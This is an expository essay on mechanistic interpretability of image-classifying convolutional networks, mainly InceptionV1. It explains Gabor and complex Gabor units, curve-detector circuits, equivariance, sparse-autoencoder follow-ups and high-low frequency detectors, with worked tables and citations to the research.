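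Almost every Gabor filter in conv2d0 has a counterpart with nearly the same weights multiplied by −1. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (Shang, Sohn and colleagues, 2016) measured this pairing in AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The paper matched each filter with the most nearly opposite filter in the same layer and computed their cosine similarity, which is −1 for exact opposites and 0 for unrelated filters. In the first layer the values clustered well below zero, whereas for random filters they were only slightly negative. The pairing was weaker in deeper layers.

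Shang and colleagues attribute the pairs to rectification. A filter for edges with light on the left gives a strong negative response to an edge with light on the right. Rectification sets that response to zero, so the network needs a second filter to keep the information. Cortical cells have a similar limitation, because they cannot fire fewer than zero impulses.

To test the explanation, they changed the rectification step so that each filter passed on its positive and negative responses separately. Networks trained this way no longer formed pairs and needed fewer weights. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network with 0.7 million weights misclassified 9.4 per cent of images, compared with 10.2 per cent for the original design with 1.4 million. The pairing therefore depends on how units pass on their responses, and a network can recognize images without it.

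### Complex Gabor units

The next layer, conv2d1, contains units that circuit researchers call complex Gabors, after complex cells. They respond to an edge of roughly one orientation, but are much less sensitive to its exact position or its polarity, meaning which side is light.

Max pooling takes the rectified responses of conv2d0 and keeps each filter's largest response in a block of 3 by 3 neighbouring positions. Since conv2d0 applies its filters at every second pixel, the block spans shifts of up to four pixels. The filters of conv2d1 are 1 by 1, so they can't combine responses from different places. A complex Gabor unit has positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including filters of opposite sign. It adds their pooled responses, so any of these filters that matches the edge can excite it.

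The effect is easy to calculate for a grating, a pattern of regular light and dark stripes. Suppose the grating has the same orientation and spacing as two Gabor filters, an even one with φ = 0 and an odd one with φ = 90°. If the grating has phase p and the largest possible response is scaled to 1, the even filter gives approximately cos p and the odd filter sin p. Their negatives give −cos p and −sin p. Sliding the grating sideways by a quarter of its spacing adds 90° to p, and swapping light and dark adds 180°. A unit whose response does not depend on p therefore tolerates changes in both position and polarity.

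The table leaves out max pooling and shows the four responses after rectification.

| Phase p | Even | Negative of even | Odd | Negative of odd | Sum | Sum of squares | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.37 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 135° | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
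| 180° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each filter gives no response over half of all phases, but the sum stays between 1 and about 1.41. Without rectification, each filter would cancel its negative and the sum would always be zero. Adding filters at the phases in between makes the sum more even. With eight filters spaced 45° apart, the highest sum is about 8 per cent above the lowest. The filters and weights in InceptionV1 are less regular than in this example, so its complex Gabors are only relatively tolerant to position.

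Olah and colleagues use the term "unioning over cases" for this pattern, in which the network detects several variants separately and then responds to any of them. They introduced the term for a later circuit that detects left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads separately before combining them. The network could instead have used one loose detector for dogs' heads that ignored the arrangement of the parts. A single filter cannot detect an edge regardless of its polarity in the same way. If a filter gives a response of 0.8 to a pattern, it gives −0.8 to the same pattern with light and dark swapped, and rectification removes the negative response. A large bias would let both responses through, but then the unit would also respond to a blank image.

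### The energy model and max pooling

Physiologists' usual model of a complex cell, the energy model, also combines filters of different phases. Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, used filters oriented in space and time to explain how people see movement. They squared the outputs of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart and added the squares. For a still image the same operation gives

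E = (even response)² + (odd response)²

For the grating above, E is cos² p + sin² p, which equals 1 at every phase. The model needs only two filters because squaring makes negative responses positive.

Real cells cannot pass on negative responses to be squared. In the 1992 paper *Half-squaring in responses of cat striate cells*, Heeger reviewed measurements from cats and found that they support a version of the energy model in which simple cells rectify their responses and then square them. Only one filter of each opposite pair responds at a time, so adding four such responses gives exactly E, as the sum of squares in the table shows. A complex Gabor unit differs from this model mainly in that it does not square the responses. Doubling the contrast of the grating therefore doubles the unit's summed input but quadruples E, although some versions of the energy model take a square root at the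 end to undo this.

Hubel and Wiesel's scheme instead combines simple cells whose receptive fields are at staggered positions. Their complex cell for vertical edges with light on the left tolerated changes in the edge's position, but apparently not in its polarity (which side is light). The energy model and the complex Gabors tolerate both kinds of change, but over a much smaller range of positions.

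Ordinary max pooling is closer to Hubel and Wiesel's proposal, because it compares one filter's responses at neighbouring positions, but it can miss a grating at some phases. If the grating's stripes repeat every eight pixels, its phase changes by 90° between positions two pixels apart. At three positions with phases of 90°, 180° and 270°, the even filter gives 0, −1 and 0, and rectification makes all three responses zero. Including the opposite filter solves this, because it gives 1 at 180°. Pooling over more positions would also work for a grating, but not for a single edge, because a filter for light on the left does not respond fully at any position to an edge with light on the right.

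Max pooling could also combine the responses of the four filters. The largest response at each phase in the table ranges from 0.71 to 1. It varies by the same factor as the sum, but it is lowest at the phases where the sum is highest. Mély and Serre describe a maximum of this kind in HMAX, which uses it to gain tolerance to position and scale.

The max pooling in InceptionV1 is poor evidence for the second claim because engineers put it there, partly following Hubel and Wiesel. The complex Gabors are better evidence because engineers did not design the network to add up filters of the same orientation and opposite sign, and the structure of a 1 by 1 filter does not favour that combination over any other.

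### What the resemblance to cortex proves

Olah and colleagues say it is widely accepted that networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer. They use this to argue for universality, the hypothesis that similar features and circuits form in different networks, and perhaps in brains. But this resemblance between networks and brains could come from the images both receive, regardless of how either processes them afterwards.

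Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, obtained similar filters without labels or any recognition task. They assumed that an image patch I is a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ, with one coefficient aᵢ for each pattern, and searched for patterns that minimize

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

In this formula, unlike the Gabor formula, φᵢ is a pattern, λ sets the balance between the two terms and σ is a scaling constant. The first term, summed over pixels, is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second penalizes codes that use many patterns at once. With S(x) = log(1 + x²), for example, the penalty is 0.69 for coefficients of 1 and 0 but 0.81 for coefficients of 0.71 and 0.71, although the squares add up to about 1 in both cases. A code is called sparse if it describes each patch with a few active patterns from a large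 set.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns, starting from random values, on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns had become small, oriented and selective for stripes of a particular width. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while simple cells are about twice as long as wide. Each also responded to a somewhat narrower range of stripe widths than a simple cell does.

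The method does not produce edges from every kind of image. When Olshausen and Field made artificial images from scattered single pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they used overlapping gratings, it learned gratings. Principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the patterns along which images vary most, failed on the same kind of photographs because most of its patterns covered the whole patch and resembled no known cortical cell. It also gave nearly the same patterns for noise that matched photographs in its mixture of coarse and fine detail but had no edges, so it had missed the edges in the photographs.

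The match in the first layer is weak evidence that a network and a brain compute alike, because edges are common in photographs and systems with quite different goals find them. A lack of edge filters would count against a model of vision, but having them does little to distinguish one model from another. Complex Gabors may be more informative, since Olshausen and Field left open how their method could account for complex cells and for simple cells' preference for one direction of movement.

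### Networks with other filters

Some newer networks make it possible to examine spatial patterns in every layer. An ordinary filter in a deep layer contains a separate grid of weights for each unit in the layer below, and these grids are hard to interpret together. A depthwise separable layer instead applies one grid to each input unit separately, then mixes the results with a 1 by 1 layer.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected depthwise grids of two sizes, over a million of each, from networks trained on ImageNet. They trained another network to compress each grid into a single number and rebuild the grid from it, then looked at grids rebuilt from numbers across the whole range and named the patterns they saw. They found ten patterns for 7 by 7 grids: spots with a surround of opposite sign, crosses, and first and second derivatives of the spots, most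 of them in several versions. These patterns accounted for 97 per cent of the grids in one small ConvNeXt V2 network but only 57 per cent in ConvMixer. In the ConvNeXt V2 network, the spots, which resemble the round receptive fields of the retina, were the most common, followed by the crosses and then the edge-like first derivatives.

Babaiee and colleagues left out each network's first layer because it learns Gabor-like filters, so their result doesn't contradict the first claim. It does show that simple spatial filters also occur in later layers. In a deep layer, a derivative filter's input is a map of where some feature occurs, so the filter responds at the border of the region that contains the feature rather than to a change in brightness.

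Grids from early and deep layers can be swapped with little or no loss of accuracy. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt network on the man-made objects in ImageNet, copied its depthwise grids into a new network, and trained only the other weights on natural objects. The new network reached 86.9 per cent accuracy, the same as one that learned its own grids. Accuracy stayed at 86.9 per cent when they repeated the grids from the first three layers through the rest of the network, and fell to 86.2 per cent when they shuffled the grids across layers.

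*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), by Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, reduced the set to eight fixed grids, and networks using them still exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. According to *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025), six of the eight approximate first derivatives, and mathematically ideal versions work almost as well as the learned grids. So these networks don't need thousands of different spatial filters, but most of the few they do need measure change from one side to the other, as an edge filter does.

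Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, went further by leaving the spatial filters at their random starting values and training only the remaining weights, including the 1 by 1 layers. On ImageNet, most of the networks they tested lost between 3.2 and 8.2 percentage points of accuracy, but ResNet-18 lost 35. The networks with the smaller losses have 1 by 1 layers after their spatial filters, which ResNet-18 lacks. A weighted sum of filters is itself a filter, and nine random 3 by 3 grids are normally enough to build any 3 by 3 grid, including an edge detector.

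To test this explanation, Gavrikov and Keuper added 1 by 1 layers directly after the random filters in a variant of ResNet-18. Accuracy with random filters rose from 37.9 per cent to 61.3, and to 72.5 when they also increased the number of random filters 64-fold. The original network with trained filters reached 72.6. The modified networks may therefore still detect edges, using filters that the 1 by 1 layers assemble from the random ones. The unmodified networks with random filters are stronger evidence that a vision network can work without edge filters at the start, because normalization and rectification come between the random filters and the mixing, so the mixing does not simply combine them into new filters.

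Random filters do worse as they get larger. In trained 9 by 9 filters, most of the variation lies near the centre, whereas random weights vary equally everywhere. Mixtures of random filters never became as sharp as trained filters. The first layer of an image network often has the largest filters, which are 7 by 7 in InceptionV1. Gavrikov and Keuper found that random filters reduced ResNet-50's accuracy less when the filters at its input were smaller.

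## Curve detectors built from edges

The third claim of the hierarchical picture is that later layers compose complex shapes from simpler ones. The strongest evidence for this in a trained network comes from ten curve detectors in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI expected to understand these units in a week but spent months on them.

The researchers chose to study curves for practical reasons. A curve is only slightly more complex than an edge, and nearly everyone accepts that networks detect edges. Arcs are easy to draw at any angle and radius, and the curve-detecting units are close enough to the input that the researchers could trace every connection back to the pixels. InceptionV1's training did not directly reward detecting curves.

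### Ten units and four claims

The curve detectors respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. A full circle of that radius is about 120 pixels across, but receptive fields in this layer are at most 91 pixels wide, so each unit responds to an arc. Unlike a straight line, an arc looks different after half a turn, so its orientation can range over a full 360 degrees. Each unit prefers one orientation and responds less as the arc turns away from it.

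The OpenAI researchers made four separate claims about these units, because people who doubt that a unit detects curves may doubt different things:

- Causality: the units respond to the curve itself and not to something that often accompanies curves.
- Generality: they respond to curves of many radii, colours, brightnesses and textures.
- Purity: they have no meaningful second function.
- Family: together they cover all orientations.

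Optimized images support the first claim. Everything in such an image is there to increase the unit's response, and these images always contained curves, even when the optimization included a diversity term. The test with rotated photographs supports the fourth claim, because each of the ten tuning curves formed a bell-shaped bump around the unit's preferred orientation. The other two claims needed closer study, so the researchers concentrated on unit 379, which they call 3b:379.

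### A close study of unit 3b:379

Before rectification, the response of 3b:379 averages about −200. It is above zero in only about 11 per cent of cases, and positive responses become exponentially rarer as they get stronger. The images that excite the unit most contain curves like the one in its optimized image, while curves that are too flat or at slightly the wrong angle excite it weakly. Straight lines and images without arcs produce responses around zero. The most negative responses come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

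Many of the photographs that excite the unit most show clocks, so the unit might have been a clock detector. To test this, the researchers multiplied the activity of each unit in mixed3a by its weight to find how much it contributed to the response. They then optimized images to excite the same mixture of mixed3a units. These images showed curves, which suggests that the unit responds mainly to the clock's rim.

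Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how the unit had responded to them. He labelled each one as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve in an opposing orientation, or unrelated. The sample contained equal numbers from each band of response, and the labels separated well by band. But many of the images he had labelled as unrelated did excite the unit. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. Pictures of the mixed3a contributions revealed subtle curves in many of these images, and the researchers suggested that the unit was better than a person at finding them.

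That last piece of evidence is partly circular. The pictures consist of whatever the contributing mixed3a units respond to, mostly lines and small curves, so they would tend to look curved even if the photograph contained nothing a person would call a curve.

Equal sampling also hides how rare strong responses are. When the researchers weighted each band by how often it occurs, most of the images labelled as curves fell among the weak or absent responses. They attributed this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, and did not calculate what share of all curves the unit detects. Instead, they calculated how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average output. Contribution depends on both the size and the frequency of a response, so a rare response of 500 counts as much as one of 50 that is ten times as common. Curves and imperfect curves contributed 55 per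 cent of the average output. The researchers attributed the rest to mislabelled images and noise, so the claim of purity depends on that explanation and on one person's labels for one unit.

Drawn curves gave clearer results. The researchers modelled these tests on experiments with curve-tuned cells in the brain, varying the orientation and radius of an arc independently. The best drawings raised the unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Tightly curved arcs excited the unit over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones, as expected, because a tight arc contains more directions. Filling the shape in or changing its colour made little difference, which is consistent with the claim that the unit responds to curves in general.

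The unit also responded weakly to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations, and to angles with one side along the preferred arc. When the researchers gradually rounded the corner of an angle until it became an arc, the strongest response rose at every step. They concluded that weak responses to edges and angles are by-products of how the network detects curves.

### From edges to arcs

The weights show how the network does this. Each stage takes its main input from the one before:

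| Layer | Units involved | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters | Pixels |
| conv2d1 | Complex Gabor units | Gabor filters of similar orientation |
| conv2d2 | Line detectors and tiny curve detectors | Complex Gabor units at neighbouring positions |
| mixed3a | Line detectors and early curve detectors | Lines and tiny curves |
| mixed3b | Curve detectors | Lines and early curves |

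The layer conv2d2 is the first whose filters can combine edges from different places. About a quarter of its 192 units respond more strongly to one long line than to a striped pattern. A few others respond to tiny curves, and their optimized images show short edge segments laid end to end along an arc.

Later stages use the same method on a larger scale. A unit can detect an arc by checking several points along it for a line or small curve that is tangent to the arc, meaning that it runs in the arc's direction at that point.

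In a simplified example, a unit receives input from line detectors in three places. It prefers an arc like the top of a circle, which rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right. Its weights are +1 for the line that matches this arc in each place, and −1 for a falling line on the left and a rising line on the right, because these are tangents of the opposite arc.

| Stimulus | Left | Middle | Right | Sum | After rectification |
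|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Angle shaped like a roof | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Level line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising line | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom of a circle | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The arc excites the unit most, angles and lines excite it less, and the opposite arc suppresses it. Without the negative weights, the bottom of a circle would excite the unit as much as a level line does. The researchers found a similar pattern of responses for 3b:379.

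In InceptionV1 itself, a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues show that when the two detect curves in the same orientation, the large positive weights form an arc, with small negative weights or zeros around them. When the two detect opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. When the orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arc where the early detector matches the curve better, as with the left and right inputs in the example.

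These grids simplify the network slightly. InceptionV1 compresses the input with a 1 by 1 layer before applying the 5 by 5 filter. To make the grids, Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two layers together, which ignores a rectification between the layers. They also found many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

### Rotated copies

When the researchers compared the grids of different curve detectors, they found the same pattern of weights turned to different angles. They call this equivariance, after a term from mathematics. A function f is equivariant if

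f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is a patch of an image, f(x) is the list of the ten curve detectors' responses to it, and g is a rotation of 36 degrees, a tenth of a circle. The left side is the list of responses to the rotated patch, and the right side is the list of responses to the original patch with each response moved one place along. If the two sides are equal, rotating the patch has the same effect as relabelling the units. For the ten curve detectors they are only approximately equal, because the units are not evenly spaced.

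The weights have a matching symmetry, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where W(a → b) is the weight from unit a to unit b, and T replaces each unit with its rotated counterpart. The weight then depends only on the angle between the two units. They illustrate this with four early and four late curve detectors a quarter-turn apart. These have sixteen connections but only four relationships: the same orientation, a quarter-turn in either direction, and a half-turn. Someone who understands those four can work out the other twelve by rotation. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these units for their clean weights and even spacing, so most connections in the family are probably less tidy.

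Families of this kind are common in the early layers. Line detectors repeat when rotated by 180 degrees, and some detectors for hatched textures repeat at 90. Other families vary in colour, and units that detect a contrast between two colours vary in both colour and angle. Swapping the two colours in such a unit has the same effect as rotating it by 180 degrees. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent, and mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for dogs' snouts that point left and right, become more prominent.

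Later units also use the curve detectors as parts. A circle detector has positive weights from curve detectors of every orientation, each placed where its arc would lie on the circle. If the arcs face away from the centre instead, the researchers call the unit an evolute detector. The network repeats this construction at several sizes. Tiny curves form small circles in mixed3a, and the curves of mixed3b form large ones in mixed4a, the next layer. Because a circle looks the same at every angle, the circle detector no longer distinguishes orientations.

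Olah and colleagues predicted that if curve detectors are a natural way for a network to describe images, they should also form in a network with rotational equivariance built in. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1, forcing half of its units to exist in sixteen rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. It classified photographs very badly because nobody had tuned it, but its version of mixed3b contained curve detectors. It also contained detectors for object boundaries, sharp protruding curves and parting fur, all of which InceptionV1 has too. The design imposed the sixteen orientations, so the evidence for the prediction is that the network used some of its copied units for curves. However, the same researchers who made the prediction also judged which units matched.

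A mathematical result may help to explain why the symmetry appears. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) proves that if a network's overall behaviour is equivariant and determines the weights closely enough, some choice of weights gives the same behaviour with every layer equivariant as well. This fits mirror images well, since a dog facing left and a dog facing right belong to the same class. It fits rotation less well, because most photographs are upright and an image classifier does not need to treat an upside-down dog like an upright one. The ten curve detectors more likely arise because small arcs occur at every angle even in upright photographs.

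### A circuit written by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a network from their description of the algorithm to check that it left out nothing essential. They set all the weights by hand, from Gabor filters through lines and early curves to full curve detectors, without copying the values from InceptionV1. The network has around 50,000 weights, but they didn't have to choose each one separately because a single template can be rotated to produce a whole family. By this reckoning, symmetry reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

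The researchers then showed both networks the same drawn curves. Across a range of radii and orientations, the handwritten units responded roughly as the trained ones did. Few explanations of a trained network have passed such a direct test. The result shows that tangents and opposing inhibition are enough to detect curves, and that a person who understands the method can reproduce it.

The handwritten copy is much less robust to colour and texture. In InceptionV1, the shape detectors in each layer also receive input from colour and texture units, which grow more sophisticated from layer to layer. Line detectors, for example, respond more strongly if the colour changes across the line, and less if it changes along the line. This may help them ignore the stripes of a repeating texture. The handwritten network reproduces the geometry of the circuit but not all of these colour and texture inputs,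 and a curve in a photograph nearly always comes with colour and texture. The two networks were most likely to agree on drawn curves.

### Echoes, combing and fragility

The OpenAI researchers also found that the first curve detectors, in conv2d2 and mixed3a, respond weakly to arcs at the opposite orientation, which the simple account does not predict. They call these responses echoes. The curve detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, so the last step, among other things, separates an arc from its opposite. The inhibition between opposing curves would have this effect.

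Surprisingly, small lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, also increase the response. The researchers call this combing, and found it in line detectors and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They also saw a hint of it in a monkey experiment by other scientists, who searched for the images that most excited a cell in V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex. One of the strongest was a round shape with lines sticking out of it.

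The researchers offered several explanations for combing without settling on one. Many curved objects have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. Combing might also help later units detect fur, or make a curve stand out from its surroundings. It could instead be a side effect of the wiring, with no purpose of its own. A line detector has to distinguish a single line from a texture of parallel stripes, and excitation by perpendicular lines may be a convenient way to do this.

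A barely visible change in an arc's angle or radius can also shift a curve detector's response by several standard deviations. The researchers saw the same fragility as early as the Gabor units of conv2d1. They had changed only these two properties of a simple drawing, and expected that changes to individual pixels could shift the response even more. This qualifies the claim of generality, because a unit may respond to nearly every kind of curve and still fail to respond to a particular one for no visible reason.

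The fourth claim, that the family covers all orientations, also has exceptions. A plot of the ten tuning curves shows two wide gaps and some smaller ones where no unit responds strongly. The researchers noted that "double curve" detectors, which respond to arcs at two quite different orientations, help fill these gaps. A few units of mixed3b would then belong to the curve family even though each responds to two orientations.

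### The missing orientations

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing orientations in combinations of units. The method was a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the activity x of a layer as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed pattern of activity across the units, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that pattern for the given image. A penalty on the strengths keeps most of them at zero. Gorton trained autoencoders on the first five layers, with about five billion samples of activity for each. The mixed3b autoencoder had eight times as many features as units and covered only the branch of the layer with 5 by 5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated.

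Gorton repeated the test with drawn curves. Some of the autoencoder's features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. The network thus represents these orientations as patterns spread over several units, which a search of individual units had missed.

A double curve detector, unit 359, divided mainly into three features, one for each of its two orientations and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger. This supports the view that the unit carries two separate curve features, but also shows that the features found depend on how the autoencoder is set up.

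Gorton called the work a very early report and presented selected examples without measuring how typical they are. A later revision added an experiment on all the branches of mixed3b together, which showed that many features are spread over several branches. Even the most concentrated feature has only about 80 per cent of its positive weight on the 5 by 5 branch. The curve features are among the most concentrated, so the spread affects them less, but an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss some features.

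*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) questions whether it makes sense to count curve features. It argues that the network represents a curve's orientation as a position on one continuous loop, and that single units and autoencoder features each capture part of that loop. An ordinary autoencoder gives each feature only one pattern, so it covers the loop with many features, each for a small range of angles. Fel and colleagues instead let a feature consist of a block of up to 16 patterns. The block's overall strength shows that a curve is present, and the mixture of patterns shows its orientation. One block responded to drawn curves at every orientation.

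To find out how the block encodes the angle, Fel and colleagues divided its response into harmonics. The first harmonic repeats once per full turn, the second twice and the third three times. They compared the result with a control signal that contained only the first harmonic and random noise. Each higher harmonic held about 0.04 per cent of the variation in the control, far less than in the block, so noise can't explain the block's higher harmonics.

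| Share of variation | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response to drawn curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| The single block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Bell-shaped tuning, standard deviation 20° | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

Fel and colleagues relate the second harmonic, which is the same for an arc and its opposite, to units whose responses repeat after 180 degrees. But the control does not rule out the simpler explanation that the harmonics come from separate units, each tuned to one orientation. The last row of the table gives the harmonics calculated for such units, assuming bell-shaped tuning curves. These values are close to the network's, so separately tuned units would produce much the same harmonics as a code designed around harmonics.

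Both descriptions can be correct. The loop describes what the layer as a whole represents, and shows why no list of ten units or twenty autoencoder features could be final. But the network rectifies each unit separately, and its weights connect units, so the division into tuned units is part of how it computes. The distinction matters little for the claim that curves are composed from edges, since the next layer must still combine edges to find an arc. It matters more for the claim that one unit detects one nameable thing, because no single unit corresponds to the missing orientations.

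### How far the case extends

Gorton and Fel and colleagues both reproduced the basic measurements, but on the same trained network. Gorton took care to use the same network because a widely used copy of InceptionV1 contained small errors in one step that changed its behaviour considerably. Evidence from other networks is more limited. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues show optimized images of curve detectors from three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and call this evidence for universality "anecdotal". The images suggest that the same feature forms in other networks, but they don't show that those networks build it from tangents in the same way. The team had planned a third article on the curve family to compare models, but Distill's list of the series includes only the first two.

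There is strong evidence that InceptionV1 builds shapes from simpler features. Its weights contain a recognizable method for assembling arcs, later units combine the arcs into circles, and a network built by hand to the same plan behaves similarly. But the process involves more than combining edges into shapes. Much of a curve detector's input comes from units that already detect curves less selectively, so the last layer partly refines a shape that the network has already found. Inhibition also does as much as excitation to define the arc.

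The choice of curves probably made composition look more typical than it is. Olah and colleagues describe curve detectors as the kind of feature one might guess in advance would exist. The researchers also wanted a feature they could draw and trace to the pixels, which favours units that can be built from simple geometry. The ten units make up about 2 per cent of mixed3b, and circuit researchers could not describe many of the layer's other units in simple terms. The findings about the ten units are no weaker for this, but they don't show what share of the network works the same way.

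The researchers' expectations also affected what they counted as a curve detector. They looked for units that each respond to one orientation and found ten. No one noticed the features for orientations between those ten until Gorton searched for patterns across units.

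## High-low frequency detectors and other features nobody predicted

The layer before the curve detectors, mixed3a, contains a family of units that the same team had not predicted. Fifteen of the layer's 256 units respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and to coarse or blurred content on the other. Fine detail has a high spatial frequency, meaning that it alternates between light and dark many times over a given distance, so the team called these units high-low frequency detectors. They offer a way to test the possible objection that circuit analysis works only for features people could have guessed in advance, such as curve detectors.

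The appendix to *Feature Visualization* had already shown optimized images for all the units of this layer in 2017, with little comment except that the textures were interesting. Olah and colleagues write in *Zoom In* that they found the units confusing at first but later saw them as simple and elegant.

### What the fifteen units respond to

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) started with the methods the team had used on curves. The optimized images for these units have a fine pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other. When the researchers added a diversity term, other aspects of the images changed but the contrast in frequency remained.

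The photographs that most excite one of the units often show a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others show a music player's brushed metal next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The units respond to a change in frequency even where no object ends, as in the watermark, so Schubert and colleagues distinguish them from boundary detectors.

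For the drawn stimuli, the researchers filled one side of an image with a fine pattern and the other with a coarse one. They independently varied the orientation of the image and the ratio between the two frequencies. They varied the ratio partly to check that a unit's preference for an orientation didn't depend on one particular pair of patterns. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and the family covered the full circle. As with arcs, half a turn produces a different stimulus, because the fine and coarse sides change places.

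This evidence is good, but there is less of it than for curve detector 3b:379. Schubert and colleagues looked at the photographs that excite a unit most, but did not sort hundreds of others by hand to see what causes weaker responses. They also present no handwritten copy of the circuit, and their case relies more on the weights.

### Two textures on opposite sides

A network could build a high-low frequency detector in at least two ways. It could first form small detectors of frequency contrast, each with its own orientation, and line them up along the boundary, much as later curve detectors line up earlier ones. The weights from each small detector would form a positive stripe down the middle of the filter. Or it could start with texture detectors that respond to any orientation, and place the fine-texture detectors on one side and the coarse-texture detectors on the other. The weights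 from each texture detector would be positive on one side of the filter and negative on the other.

The weights fit the second design. Most of the strong connections from conv2d2 to one of the detectors either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the opposite. The same two groups of conv2d2 units connect to every detector in the family, and only the spatial arrangement of the connections differs.

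To check that the groups were real, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple patterns. For two patterns, the approximation can be written as

w(i, p) ≈ hᵢ · H(p) + lᵢ · L(p)

Here w(i, p) is the weight from unit i of conv2d2 at position p. The numbers hᵢ and lᵢ are unit i's shares in two groups, and are the same for the whole family of detectors. H(p) and L(p), which can be positive or negative, map where each group excites or inhibits a particular detector. The shares cannot be negative, which makes each group easy to interpret as a set of units that work together.

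The researcher chooses how many groups the method returns, so the two groups are informative only if each corresponds to something. An image optimized for the first group shows a generic fine texture, and one optimized for the second shows a smooth, blurred pattern. Schubert and colleagues then filled images with a single texture and varied its frequency and orientation. Orientation had little effect on either group. The first responded to high frequencies and the second to low ones, so the researchers named them the HF-factor and the LF-factor. Neither factor depends on a single unit. The five largest shares in the HF-factor range from 0.93 down to 0.55, and those in the LF-factor from 0.44 down to 0.34.

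The two maps have opposite signs almost everywhere, so the HF-factor excites a detector where the LF-factor inhibits it. In a simplified, hypothetical example, a detector has weights of +1 for fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right, and weights of −1 for coarse texture on the left and fine texture on the right. Each factor gives 1 if its texture fills a side, 0.5 if it fills half, and 0 if it is absent.

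| Stimulus | From the left side | From the right side | Sum | After rectification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, coarse right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Coarse left, fine right | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Fine everywhere | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse everywhere | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine above, coarse below | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows how a detector can depend on orientation even though its two inputs don't. With fine texture above and coarse texture below, each side contains equal amounts of both, so the contributions cancel. Without the negative weights, a uniform texture would produce a response of 1, half the response to the preferred stimulus.

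Schubert and colleagues noticed that the weights in each column have a 1:2:1 ratio, as in the Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in images. This makes sense because an edge filter subtracts the brightness on one side from that on the other, and these units do the same with the amount of fine detail.

The factorization simplifies the network. One conv2d2 unit already responds to a contrast between textures, so it should contribute a positive stripe, as in the first design, but its weights follow the pattern of the HF-factor, perhaps because it responds more strongly to fine texture in general. The HF-factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain why those colours fill the fine side of the optimized images. The 1 by 1 step that compresses these units' input is similar enough to the factorization that it could make the two groups look cleaner than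 they otherwise would, but similar factors also appear in networks without this step.

### From frequency contrast to object boundaries

To find out how the network uses the fifteen units, Schubert and colleagues ranked the units in the next layer, mixed3b, by the overall size of their weights from these fifteen. They measured size as the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so positive and negative weights counted equally. Eight of the top twenty units help detect boundaries. High-low frequency detectors also contribute to units for bumps, notches, lines, curves and an hourglass shape.

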